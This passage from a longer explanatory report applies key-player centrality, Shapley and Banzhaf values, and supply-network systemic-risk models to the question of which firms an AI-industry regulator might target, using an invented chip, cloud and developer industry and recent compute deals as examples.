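| 2 and 8 | One linked to player 1, in different groups | 64.0 | 27.7 |
| 3 and 8 | Neither linked to player 1, in different groups | 59.4 | 32.3 |
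| 1 and 2 | Player 1 and any other player | 56.7 | 35.0 |
| 2 and 6 | Both linked to player 1, in the same group | 50.4 | 41.3 |
| 2 and 3 | One linked to player 1, in the same group | 47.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 and 4 | Neither linked to player 1, in the same group | 42.2 | 49.5 |

Of the 55 possible pairs, 25 cause a larger loss than the pair the step-by-step method finds. Removing a random pair would cause an average loss of 55.6, almost as much as the method's 56.7. Player 1 is important largely because it extends the paths of the players around it. Removing players 2 and 7 weakens both groups from within and halves the number of player 1's links.

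Temurshoev (2008), in *Who's who in networks. Wanted*, gave a formula for the removal loss of a group of any size, for directed as well as two-way links. For two-way links it is

c_S = b_Sᵀ (M_SS)⁻¹ b_S

where b_S lists the centralities of the group's members, the superscript T turns this column into a row, and M_SS contains the weights of the paths between them. As with one player, this group intercentrality equals the weight of all paths that touch the group, and it counts a path once even if it touches several members. For a pair it becomes

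c = (mⱼⱼbᵢ² + mᵢᵢbⱼ² − 2mᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ)/(mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ − mᵢⱼ²)

Players 2, 6 and 7 have the same individual scores, so the effect of removing any two of them differs only through mᵢⱼ, the weight of the paths between the pair. This weight is 0.42 for players 2 and 7, and 1.25 for players 2 and 6, who are direct neighbours. Removing players 2 and 7 reduces activity more, because many of the paths through player 6 are already lost when player 2 is removed. Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021) proved in *Structural Interventions in Networks* that, in general, among groups of the same size, the loss from removal is larger when members have higher centralities and smaller when the paths within the group are heavier. *Influence and Connectivity in Networks* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why choosing members one at a time fails.

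By this reasoning, other things being equal, removing both Amazon and Anthropic would reduce total activity by less than their individual scores suggest, because Amazon hosts Anthropic and partly finances it. Amazon and SpaceXAI have fewer known ties, so the losses from removing both should overlap less.

Borgatti's group selection issue has the same cause, but the best pair to remove for breaking up a network can differ from the best pair for reducing activity. Removing players 1 and 2 leaves only 16 of the 36 pairs of remaining players able to reach each other, and no other pair's removal leaves fewer. Removing players 2 and 7 leaves all 36 pairs able to do so. A regulator who wanted to stop information or stolen software from spreading would choose player 1 and any other player, while one who wanted to reduce total activity would choose players 2 and 7.

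Ignoring overlap matters much more in some networks than in others. Temurshoev studied an invented terrorist network of 18 people in three dense groups, with a = 0.1. The two people with the highest individual scores, 4 and 13, had a joint removal loss of 8.297, almost the same as the 8.307 for the best pair, 4 and 11. The top four individuals had a joint removal loss of 14.25, compared with 14.69 for the best group of four. In a ten-player network that Sun and colleagues analysed at a = 0.2, the top two individuals had a joint removal loss of 8.75, while the best pair had 10.29 and included neither of them.

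### Finding a key group in a large network

*Delinquent Networks* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2010) extends the policy of removing one key player to removing a key group, the set of a given size whose joint removal would reduce total activity most. Finding this group is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems quickly. No such method is known.

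One of those problems is to decide whether a network has k nodes that together touch every link. Suppose again that there is no rivalry, so that activity equals bᵢ. After k of n players leave, each of the others still has an activity of at least 1, so the total is at least n − k. It is exactly n − k only if no links are left. Anyone who could find the key group could therefore check whether removing it leaves a total of n − k, and so learn whether k nodes can together touch every link.

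For a regulator, this difficulty depends on the number of candidates. Cen and colleagues' map of 4,520 organisations contains about sixteen quadrillion possible groups of five. But the 36 firms they started their search with form only 376,992, all of which a computer can evaluate quickly.

When there are too many groups to check, a group can be built one player at a time, each time adding the player whose removal causes the largest additional loss. Removing the resulting group is guaranteed to cause at least a fixed fraction of the largest loss possible for a group of that size, provided that removing a player never causes a larger additional loss because others have already gone. The total weight of the paths that touch a group meets this condition, because a path can be destroyed only once.

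Suppose removing the best group of k players would cause a loss of L, and the players the method has removed so far cause a smaller loss. Also removing the whole best group would bring the loss to at least L. If losses overlap, at least one member of that group would close at least 1/k of the remaining gap to L on its own, and the method picks a player that does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the loss is at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of L, which is 75% for pairs and at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) for larger groups.

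In the eleven-player network, the method achieved 56.7 out of 67.2, or 84%. But the guarantee applies to the sum of the centralities, B, and when there is rivalry, total activity does not fall in proportion to B. If γ is half of λ, the method achieves only 65% of the possible fall in activity.

The guarantee fails completely when actors can replace each other. Suppose activity in the invented industry is again measured by the number of training runs, N is abroad and out of the regulator's reach, and the regulator can remove two of the other five actors. Removing either cloud alone stops no runs, so the step-by-step method picks two developers and stops 2 runs, whereas removing both clouds would stop all 3. With a hundred developers, the method would still stop only 2 runs, while removing both clouds would stop all 100.

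The proof fails because removing cloud B reduces total activity by 0 while A is present, but by 3 once A has gone. Checking every pair would solve the problem here, but if there were three interchangeable clouds, removing any two would still reduce activity by 0. A regulator can avoid this by first identifying which firms could take over each other's customers, then treating each such set as one candidate.

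### When the regulator cannot remove anyone

Regulators seldom close a firm and are more likely to limit what it does, so a ranking based on removal may not be of much use to them. In their 2006 paper, Ballester and colleagues address a more general case, in which the planner holds one player's activity at a fixed level s (zero for removal) and the others choose freely.

Total activity changes linearly with s, so halving a player's activity reduces the total by exactly half as much as removing the player would. At a = 0.2, for example, holding player 1 at 4.17 instead of 8.33 reduces the total from 91.7 to 70.8. Player 1's own cut accounts for a fifth of this reduction, and the other players' responses account for the rest. If a regulator can cut any one firm's activity by a fixed percentage, it should therefore choose the firm with the highest intercentrality, as it would if it were removing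 a firm.

The ranking can change if the regulator can cut each firm by the same absolute amount. The best target is then the firm with the highest loss per unit of its own activity, cᵢ/bᵢ. In the invented industry with one-way encouragement, this ratio is 1.64 for N, 1.60 for a cloud and 1.00 for a developer. N becomes the best target, even though a cloud invests more, because each unit N invests has a slightly stronger influence on the other firms. A regulator that changes a firm's incentives and lets it choose its own activity needs a different score, which *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (2018) calls keyness.

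A planner might also force some players to act in the hope that others will follow. *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games* (2020) looks for the smallest set of players that would get the others to follow, when each player has only two options and their choices are strategic complements. This problem is also computationally hard. Picking the most central players did up to 70% worse than an algorithm designed for the problem.

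A government can also cut a relationship and leave both firms in business, for example by blocking an investment or banning a particular export. *Delinquent Networks* includes a policy that targets links this way. In the eleven-player network at a = 0.2, cutting only the link between players 1 and 2 reduces total activity from 91.7 to 71.8. This is almost half the effect of removing player 1 and all four of its links.

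The remaining players' response is harder to predict if they can leave. In their 2004 paper, Ballester and colleagues let potential criminals take a job instead, and calculated the highest level of crime that could persist after each removal. With a low wage, player 1 was still the key player at a = 0.2. With a wage three times as high, removing player 2 lowered that level more, because the other four members of player 2's group then also gave up crime. The difference in total crime was under 1%, partly because this version of the game includes strong rivalry, but the example shows that one removal can lead to several departures. Among cloud hosts, similarly, closing one developer could make a small host unprofitable and leave its other customers without compute.

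All these versions let players change how much they do, and some let them quit, but none lets them find new partners. AI firms can sometimes find new partners faster than they can build a data centre, since some compute agreements, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX, are easy to end. If a host closed and its customers found room elsewhere, the formula would overstate the loss. Its assumption of a fixed network would be more realistic if the other hosts were full, because customers could not replace the links they had lost.

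## How can influence be divided among actors who achieve nothing alone?

The six actors in the invented industry achieve nothing alone, unlike the players in the removal game, but together they complete three training runs. The removal losses add up to 6 rather than 3, so they don't show how much of this output to attribute to each actor. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the three runs into shares that always add up to 3.

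### Joining in random order

Imagine that the actors join the industry one at a time, and that each earns credit for the runs that become possible when it joins. If the order is X, N, B, Y, A, Z, then X and N earn nothing, B earns 1 by making X's run possible, Y earns 1, A earns nothing and Z earns 1. An actor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

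where n is the number of actors, |S| is the size of S, and the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is i's marginal contribution to them.

Six actors can arrive in 720 orders, but it is easier to take the runs one at a time. Only N, A, B and X affect X's run:

- X earns the credit if N and at least one cloud have already arrived. If X comes last of the four, which has a probability of 1/4, this is certain. If X comes third, it is true unless N is the one still missing, so in two cases out of three. The total is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12.
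- N earns 5/12 by the same reasoning, because X's run needs N just as much as it needs X.
- A earns the credit only if N and X have arrived and B has not. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so A earns 1/12, and so does B.

N takes part in all three runs, so its Shapley value is 3 × 5/12 = 5/4. Each cloud gets 3 × 1/12 = 1/4, and each developer gets 5/12 from its own run. The total is 5/4 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 5/12 = 3.

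Each cloud gets a share even though the industry could lose either one without losing a run. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a similar case with gloves. One person has a left glove, two others have a right glove each, and a pair sells for $1. The owner of the left glove gets 2/3 of a dollar and the other two get 1/6 each. Under pure competition, the price of a right glove would fall to zero. Shapley's value credits the more numerous side with some bargaining power because its members could agree to hold gloves back. That credit shrinks quickly as substitutes are added. With a third cloud in the invented industry, each cloud would get only 1/10.

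### The conditions behind the formula

Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, list four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what everyone achieves together.
- Symmetry: an actor's share depends on what it contributes and not on who it is.
- Null player: an actor that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
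- Additivity: if the worth function is the sum of two others, each actor's share is the sum of its shares in those two. This is what allowed the calculation above to treat each run separately.

The game theorist Roger Myerson showed that a single condition, balanced contributions, can replace the last three. It requires that i loses as much when j leaves as j loses when i leaves. In the invented industry, N's value falls from 5/4 to 5/6 if X leaves, and X's value falls from 5/12 to 0 if N leaves. Each loses 5/12, which is a third of N's value and all of X's.

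### Why the Banzhaf index ranks the clouds higher

The Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 to measure voting power, also averages marginal contributions, but it gives every group of the other actors the same probability. Each other actor is therefore independently present with probability 1/2. Developer X adds a run if N is present (probability 1/2) and at least one cloud is too (3/4), which gives 3/8. N gets 3/8 from each of three runs, or 9/8 in total. Cloud A matters if N is present and B is absent (1/4), and it then serves 1.5 developers on average, which gives 3/8.

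| Actor | Removal loss | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 3 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| A or B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| X, Y or Z | 1 | 0.42 | 0.375 |

Clouds and developers tie on the Banzhaf index but not on the Shapley value because the two measures make different assumptions about how likely the other actors are to take part. If each of the others takes part with probability t, a developer adds t²(2 − t) runs on average and a cloud adds 3t²(1 − t). The Banzhaf index sets t to 1/2, where these amounts are equal. At lower values of t, a cloud adds more than a developer because the other cloud is probably missing. The developer adds more at higher values, such as t = 0.9, where it adds 0.89 runs and a cloud adds only 0.24. The Shapley value averages over all values of t from 0 to 1, and developers score higher because their advantage at high values outweighs the clouds' advantage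 at low ones. At t = 1, all the other actors take part, so the amount an actor adds equals its removal loss.

All three measures in the table therefore average the same marginal contributions with different weights. Game theorists call such averages semivalues. Tarkowski and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that always distributes the total exactly. The Banzhaf figures also add up to 3 here, but only by coincidence. If B closed, they would add up to 2.25, even though the remaining actors could still complete three runs.

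The right weights depend on the situation the regulator is preparing for. Tarkowski and colleagues describe a delivery network in which two unknown nodes contain a spy, and an inspector can visit only one node. The inspector should visit node c, even though nodes a and b lie on the most delivery routes, 44 each. Clearing a spy from c would make an average of 24.75 routes safe, compared with 16.75 for a or b, because many of the routes through a also pass through b, where the other spy may be. Similarly, a regulator preparing for one firm to fail in an otherwise healthy industry should give most weight to nearly complete groups. If it is preparing for a crisis in which several firms fail at once, it should give more weight to small groups, which would rank the clouds higher.

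### What a group is worth

The values of A and B add up to 1/2. If A and B act as one cloud host, every run needs N, the joint host and a developer, and each of the three gets 1/3 per run. The joint host's value over the three runs is then 3 × 1/3 = 1, twice the sum of the separate values. N's value falls from 5/4 to 1 and each developer's from 5/12 to 1/3, because N and the developers can no longer turn to another cloud host.

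*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) uses this method of merging a group into one player to help an outside decision-maker choose a group, such as police choosing which members of a criminal network to arrest. The members need not know one another or agree to cooperate, since the decision-maker coordinates them. The paper also explains that the worth v(S) is a poor guide to the importance of S because it counts only what S can achieve without outside help. By that measure, the two clouds are worth 0.

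Flores and colleagues recount a theorem by the economist Ilya Segal that merging two players raises their combined value if the presence of any outsider makes them less complementary, and lowers it if the presence of any outsider makes them more complementary. The clouds gain from merging because they become substitutes only once N and a developer are present. N and X lose because they become complements only once a cloud is present. Their merged value is 3/2, but their separate values add up to 5/3. A high merged value therefore reflects what the members gain by bargaining together, not the damage their absence would do.

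Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, propose a group value that is closer to damage. They remove the group's members one by one, recalculate the Shapley values each time, and add up the value each member has just before it is removed. For the clouds, A has a value of 1/4 when it is removed. B is then indispensable and has a value of 1, so the pair's value is 5/4. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that the order of removal doesn't affect the total, which they call the Union Shapley value.

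| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Merged value | Union Shapley value | Runs lost if both leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3 |
| N and A | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 3 |
| N and X | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 3 |
| X and Y | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2 |
| A and X | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1 |

The sum ranks the two clouds last, although losing both would stop everything. Merging moves them above any two developers but still below the pairs that include N. The Union Shapley value ranks the pairs in the same order as the number of lost runs.

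The merged value and the Union Shapley value can also differ for complements. In an example by Kępczyński and Skibski, two teams of two people each make one unit of a good, and each person is essential to their team. The merged value is 1 for both a complete team and a pair with one member from each team. But removing a complete team stops one unit, while removing one person from each team stops both. The Union Shapley value reflects this difference, at 1/2 for the complete team and 1 for the mixed pair. A regulator who wants to know which pair could do the most harm by withdrawing should use the Union Shapley value, while one worried about two hosts coordinating their prices would learn more from the merged value.

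### A sign for substitutes and complements

The synergy of two actors depends on who else is present. The Shapley interaction index reduces it to one number per pair. Let i and j arrive together as one unit, and average their synergy relative to the actors who have already arrived:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

For the two clouds, each developer contributes −1 to the synergy if N and that developer have already arrived. This happens in a third of the orders, so the index for three developers is −1. For N and developer X, the synergy is 1 if at least one cloud has already arrived. This happens in two thirds of the orders, so the index is +2/3. The index is +1/2 for N and a cloud, +1/6 for a cloud and a developer, and 0 for two developers.

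*A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) suggests comparing the index with the group's merged value when a group can only succeed or fail. One might expect the index to be close to the merged value if the members can succeed only together, and close to minus that value if each can succeed without the others. The clouds fit the second case exactly, with an index of −1 and a merged value of 1.

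Two actors can be strongly related even when their index is near zero, because the index is an average. If the industry had a third cloud, C, A and B would still be perfect substitutes, but their index would be only −1/4, since either of them usually adds nothing if C has already arrived.

The sign is also harder to interpret for groups of three. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains that the index extends to larger groups by taking the interaction of all but one member when the last is present and subtracting their interaction when the last is absent. A and B have no synergy when C is present and negative synergy when C is absent, so the subtraction gives the three interchangeable clouds an index of +1. In an industry with only one cloud, N, the index for N and X would also be +1, although each of them is essential to X's run. A regulator looking for substitutes should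 therefore start with pairs.

### When members must be connected

The worth function lets any cloud serve any developer. In practice, a developer may have contracts with only some hosts, or software that runs on only some. The Myerson value accounts for this. It starts with a network of possible cooperation, splits each group into its connected parts, and adds up the worth of the parts. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game. Tarkowski and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a connected group of k people is worth k². Three people with no links between them are worth 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If a fourth person linked to all of them joins, the group is worth 4² = 16.

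In the invented industry, the original network changes nothing, because any group that can complete a run is already connected. But suppose that Z can deal only with B:

| Actor | Z can use only B | Z can use A or B |
|---|---|---|
| N | 7/6 | 5/4 |
| A | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| X or Y | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Z | 1/3 | 5/12 |

A new link between A and Z raises the values of both by 1/12. Under the Myerson value, the two ends of a new link always gain equally. N also gains 1/12, and B loses 1/4 because Z no longer depends on it. A regulator could use such a calculation to see which hosts would lose influence if developers could switch more easily.

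Calculating the Myerson value requires a map of which firms could work together, including those that do not yet. If the map omits firms that could work together but have not yet signed a contract, the value overstates how much a developer depends on its current host.

### Fast methods mostly measure reach

Thirty-six firms can form about 69 billion groups, and each additional firm doubles the number. One solution is to draw random orders of the firms and average the credit each firm receives. In the invented industry, 10,000 random orders would estimate a developer's value with a typical error of about 0.005. Sampling works less well in large networks. *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues, 2014) reports that sampling took 300,000 iterations to reach an error margin of 40% in a network of about 16,000 nodes.

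They found exact formulas for several games in which a group's worth depends on how much of the network it reaches. In the simplest game, the worth is the number of nodes that are in the group or directly linked to it. If nodes join the group in random order, the first to join among node j and its d neighbours gets the credit for reaching j. Each of these d + 1 nodes is equally likely to be first, so each receives an average credit of 1/(1 + d). A node's total is the sum of its shares for reaching itself and each of its neighbours, which a computer can calculate for every node in one pass through the network. On a map of the power grid in the western United States, this was about 1,600 times faster than sampling with a 10% error margin.

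Other versions count the nodes within a certain distance, give nearby nodes more weight, or count a node only if it has several links to the group. Michalak and colleagues solved four of the five games exactly, and their approximation for the fifth had an error of about 5% in large networks.

In the simplest of these games, each cloud in the invented industry gets 23/15, or about 1.53, while N and each developer get 11/15, or about 0.73. N scores no higher than a developer, although no run is possible without N, because contributions to reach overlap. N alone reaches itself and both clouds, so it is worth 3. X alone is also worth 3, but together they are worth only 4, so their synergy is −2, whereas in production they are complements. Two nodes can never be complements in this game, because neither can add more reach to the other than it has alone. The fast formula suits a regulator who wants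 to spread a security warning through the industry, but not one who wants to know whose participation a training run requires.

Szczepański (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, proves that computing the Shapley value is #P-hard in connectivity games, where a group's worth depends on whether its members form a connected network. A fast method for these games would also solve a large class of difficult counting problems. Joint production can be easier to handle if the worth function is a sum of separate runs, because additivity lets a regulator calculate each run's shares from its few possible participants and add them up.

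### Finding the best group

Choosing a group by the value it adds when its members act as one is harder than ranking individuals. In *Maximizing Influence-based Group Shapley Centrality*, Becker, D'Angelo and Gilbert (2020) study how news spreads through a social network when some unknown people are already spreading it. They look for the group of k people that would add most to the spread on average.

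Suppose a person could hear the news from any of four others, or could already be spreading it. A group containing one of these five people gets 1/5 of the credit for reaching that person, because that is its chance of being first. A group containing two of them gets 1/4, three gets 1/3, four gets 1/2, and all five gets 1. The fifth member adds as much as the first four together, so a method that adds one person at a time can overlook a group whose value appears only when it is complete.

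Becker and colleagues prove that finding a nearly best group is, up to a constant factor, as hard as finding the k nodes in a network with the most links among themselves. Under common assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value when k can be large. Their method guarantees roughly 63% of the best value divided by k, or 32% for pairs and 13% for groups of five. By contrast, the step-by-step search for a key group guarantees at least 63% for groups of any size.

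The group with the highest Union Shapley value is hard to find for the same reason the key group is. If a group's worth is the number of links inside it, the highest-valued group of a given size touches every link in the network, provided any group of that size can, and finding such a group is a hard problem. But for a regulator with a few dozen candidates, a computer can check every pair or group of three.

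### Should a regulator rely on these shares?

One objection is that the axioms describe a fair division of something valuable, while a regulator wants to reduce risk. For example, a security contractor that keeps copies of every developer's models adds no training run to any group, so the null player axiom gives it a value of 0, although a break-in there could release all the models. Similarly, N's value of 5/4 is 42% of the total, but inspecting N would not necessarily remove 42% of the risk.

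Choosing a worth function that measures harm would give the contractor a positive value, but there are many ways to measure harm. Suppose that the danger comes from the first model of a certain kind that anybody trains, and that later ones add nothing. The worth of a group is then 1 if it can complete at least one run and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, the regulator may still count runs but learn that each cloud has room for only two. The shares of the total become:

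| What the worth function measures | N | A or B | X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 42% | 8% | 14% |
| Number of runs, with room for two per cloud | 39% | 13% | 12% |
| Whether any run is possible | 58% | 13% | 5% |

A developer ranks above a cloud in the first row and below it in the other two. In the last row, each developer is easier to replace than each cloud, because three developers can substitute for one another but only two clouds can. The axioms cannot determine which row is right, because they apply only after somebody has chosen the worth function.

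The shares also depend on which firms count as one actor. Google, for example, rents out compute and owns Google DeepMind. If cloud A similarly owned developer X, treating them as one node would give them 2/3, the sum of their separate values. But A, which had tied for last place, would now be part of the second most important node. B's value would fall from 1/4 to 1/6, even though B itself had not changed, because X would always arrive with its own cloud. N's value would rise from 5/4 to 4/3. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in fixed blocs, avoids part of this problem by dividing a bloc's value among its members. It gives A 1/4 and X 5/12, as before, but B still gets only 1/6.

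These objections weigh less if the regulator has something to divide, such as the cost of inspections. Economists have used Shapley shares to divide the risk of a banking system among individual banks. The axioms are also less arbitrary for risk than they may appear. Tarkowski and colleagues explain that H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and the null player condition with strong monotonicity, which requires that an actor's value not fall if its marginal contribution to every group stays the same or rises. If worth measures harm, a regulator would want any score to meet this condition, since a firm that has become more critical in every situation should not drop down the list.

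A regulator choosing whom to oversee can reduce the other problems by publishing results for several worth functions and several definitions of a firm, along with the values of the most important pairs. In the invented industry, N comes first under all three worth functions, so a decision to oversee N would not depend on which one the regulator chose. The order of clouds and developers does depend on that choice, so the regulator would need to defend the choice. Publishing the pair values would also keep the two clouds from being overlooked when they rank at the bottom of the list. However, all three worth functions assume that nobody can replace N, and a regulator cannot tell from a table of shares whether that is true.

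## How does the ranking change when an input cannot be replaced?

In the invented industry, training stops without chip supplier N because nothing can replace its chips. If developers could make up for missing chips by buying more of something else, losing N would only slow the industry. The size of the loss depends on how a firm combines its inputs, which economists describe with a production function, a formula for output given the amount of each input.

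Suppose a firm uses three inputs, a, b and c, with equal weight, and normally has 1 unit of each. If the inputs can replace one another, output is (a + b + c)/3, and a 60% cut in one of them lowers output by 20%. If they cannot, the scarcest input limits output to min(a, b, c), and the same cut lowers output by 60%. The second formula is called a Leontief production function. It makes every input essential, since having more of the others does not make up for a shortage of one.

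The choice of formula matters most for cheap inputs. Suppose every run in the invented industry also needs a cooling part from a small firm P. Chips account for 60% of the money spent on a run's inputs, cloud services for 36% and the cooling part for 4%. Clouds A and B each host half the work and have no spare capacity.

| Firm lost | Share of spending | Output lost if inputs add up | Output lost if each kind of input is essential |
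|---|---|---|---|
| N | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| A or B | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| P | 4% | 4% | 100% |

A regulator can work out the ranking from the firms' accounts if the inputs' contributions are simply added together. P ranks last in that case, but ties for first if none of the inputs can be replaced.

### The riskiest firms in Hungary

Real economies lie between these extremes. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used anonymised tax records to reconstruct who supplied whom among 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. They described production with a generalised Leontief function, which allows for both kinds of input:

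xᵢ = min[ min over essential k of Πᵢₖ/αᵢₖ , βᵢ + (1/αᵢ) Σ over non-essential k of Πᵢₖ ]

Πᵢₖ is the amount of input k that firm i has, and αᵢₖ is the amount it needs per unit of output. βᵢ is what the firm can produce with no non-essential inputs, and αᵢ is its total spending on inputs per unit of output. For example, a tyre maker might spend 80% of its input budget on rubber, which is essential, and 20% on consultants, who are not. Losing all the consultants would lower output by 20%, while losing half the rubber would lower it by 50%.

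The researchers then simulated the failure of each firm in turn. The failed firm's customers produce less because they lack an input, and its suppliers produce less because they lose orders. Both effects spread from firm to firm until production levels settle. A firm's economic systemic risk index is the share of the network's total output lost when that firm fails.

Suppliers of the same product can partly replace one another, depending on their market shares. Suppose a supplier with 10% of its market provides half of a customer's supply of one input, and its production falls by a fifth. The customer would lose 10% of its output if it could not buy elsewhere, but the model reduces this loss to 1% because competitors hold the other 90% of the market.

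Diem and colleagues could not observe which inputs were essential, so they compared four assumptions. In the one they consider most realistic, firms that make physical goods need all their physical inputs, and every other input is non-essential.

| Essential inputs | Firms in the top group | Output lost if one of them fails |
|---|---|---|
| None (inputs add up) | No such group | |
| Physical inputs of physical producers | 32 | About 23% |
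| All inputs of physical producers | 47 | About 23% |
| All inputs of all firms | 66 | About 42% |

In the realistic scenario, 32 firms each put almost the same share of output at risk, so they form a plateau when firms are ranked by that share. Only 165 firms put more than 1% at risk. The plateau disappears when production is purely additive, so it comes from essential inputs and not from the network alone.

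The plateau has two causes. About two thirds of its members form a core in which firms depend on one another for critical inputs, directly or through other members. If one fails, the rest fail too, so the loss is the same whichever fails first. The other third supply the core. They are mostly small and would not be risky if they sold to different customers.

For most firms, size explains about 90% of the variation in the index when both are on logarithmic scales. Among firms on the plateau, size explains none of it, although the largest is thousands of times the size of the smallest. When an ordinary firm fails, the loss is mainly its own output and part of its neighbours', so it grows with the firm's size. The failure of any plateau firm, however small, eliminates the output of the core and everything that depends on it.

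The 32 losses therefore overlap almost completely, like those of N and a developer. Diem and colleagues calculate that these firms account for 45% of all systemic risk, but this figure counts the same losses repeatedly. Across all firms, the index adds up to about 16 times the network's output, so a regulator cannot use it to divide responsibility.

Membership also changes quickly. Of the 32 plateau firms in 2016, 12 had left by 2017, possibly because a customer had found a second supplier, so a regulator would have to update its list every year. The study also leaves out imports and exports, which is a serious gap for AI because most countries import their chips. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) describes the index as a measure of a firm's relevance to the system rather than a full simulation of a real shock.

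### Why sales are a poor guide to large losses

Economists have a reason for measuring a firm's importance by its sales. Under Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small percentage fall in one producer's productivity lowers national output by that percentage times the producer's sales as a share of GDP:

d log Y / d log Aᵢ = λᵢ

Here Y is national output, Aᵢ is the producer's productivity and λᵢ is its sales share. If the share is 4%, a 1% fall in its productivity lowers output by 0.04%. The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which the price of a good equals the value of having slightly more of it. In such an economy, resources are already in their best uses, so moving a few of them barely changes output.

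Sales share can understate the damage from a large shock when an input is hard to replace. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. Their equal sales make them equally important under Hulten's theorem, but a large cut in electricity would do far more damage than a similar cut at Walmart. When an input has no good substitute, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls. Its sales share therefore grows as it becomes scarcer, and each further cut does more damage than the last.

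The oil crisis of the 1970s is an example. Crude oil sales rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell 13% below its trend. Multiplying that fall by the 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%, almost three times as much.

Baqaee and Farhi add that products from different industries are mostly complements, while those from firms in the same industry are mostly substitutes. Sales therefore tend to understate the damage from a large shock to a whole industry and overstate the damage from losing one firm in it. A regulator that ranked AI companies by revenue would probably make both mistakes, underrating cloud hosts as a group and overrating a single host whose customers could go elsewhere. The Hungarian plateau firms are exceptions to the single-firm pattern because their customers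 have few alternative suppliers.

*Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2025) estimates a network of 6.5 million American firms from public statistics and simulates failures under two assumptions about substitution. The failure of a firm among the riskiest 0.1% reduced output by an average of 0.09% when buyers could largely replace a lost supplier, and by 1.3%, about 14 times as much, when they could not. Some small firms also became critical under the second assumption. That assumption is extreme, because losing any supplier that receives at least 5% of a buyer's spending can stop the buyer's production, even if another firm sells the same product.

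### How quickly can AI developers replace a supplier?

A regulator would have to change the Hungarian index's assumptions to apply it to AI. Cloud hosts and AI developers count as service firms, so the realistic scenario would treat all their inputs as non-essential. Diem and colleagues' example is a software company that can keep writing code on its old machines when new computers arrive late. This fits a developer waiting for more chips, but not one that has lost its data centre.

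Whether an input is essential also depends on how long the loss lasts. Suppose that runs in the invented industry can now use chips that N delivered earlier. X and Y train at cloud A, Z trains at cloud B, and each cloud has room for two runs. Within weeks, no developer can move to another cloud. Within months, developers can move, but the clouds cannot expand. Within years, the clouds can expand, but the old chips need replacing and only N sells new ones.

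| Firm lost | Runs lost within weeks | Within months | Within years |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking reverses. The hosts matter most in an emergency, but the chip supplier matters most over the next decade.

How long it takes to replace an input is uncertain. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which can sign new hosts very quickly. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, in The Information, covers its agreements with SpaceX, Google and others. In August 2026, its new hosts included Volta, a seven-month-old company, under a $10 billion agreement. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) compares that agreement to a hedging strategy. *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by 1 September Anthropic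 also had a six-year, $35 billion agreement with Lambda.

However, a developer that has signed a contract for compute may not be able to move a training run there yet. Anthropic also reportedly agreed to spend $45 billion over six years at an Nscale campus in West Virginia that was still being planned (Hsiao, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*). Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, while its chip contracts came to about $800 billion (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). At that rate of spending, the contracts would last about 45 years, so most of the capacity must be for later use.

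Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is better evidence that a developer can change hosts within months, because it covers a data centre that already existed. But few hosts have a whole data centre to spare, and a developer with less money might not have won the contract. If SpaceX cancelled, its 90 days' notice would give Anthropic enough time to sign a new contract, but probably not enough for anyone to build a large data centre.

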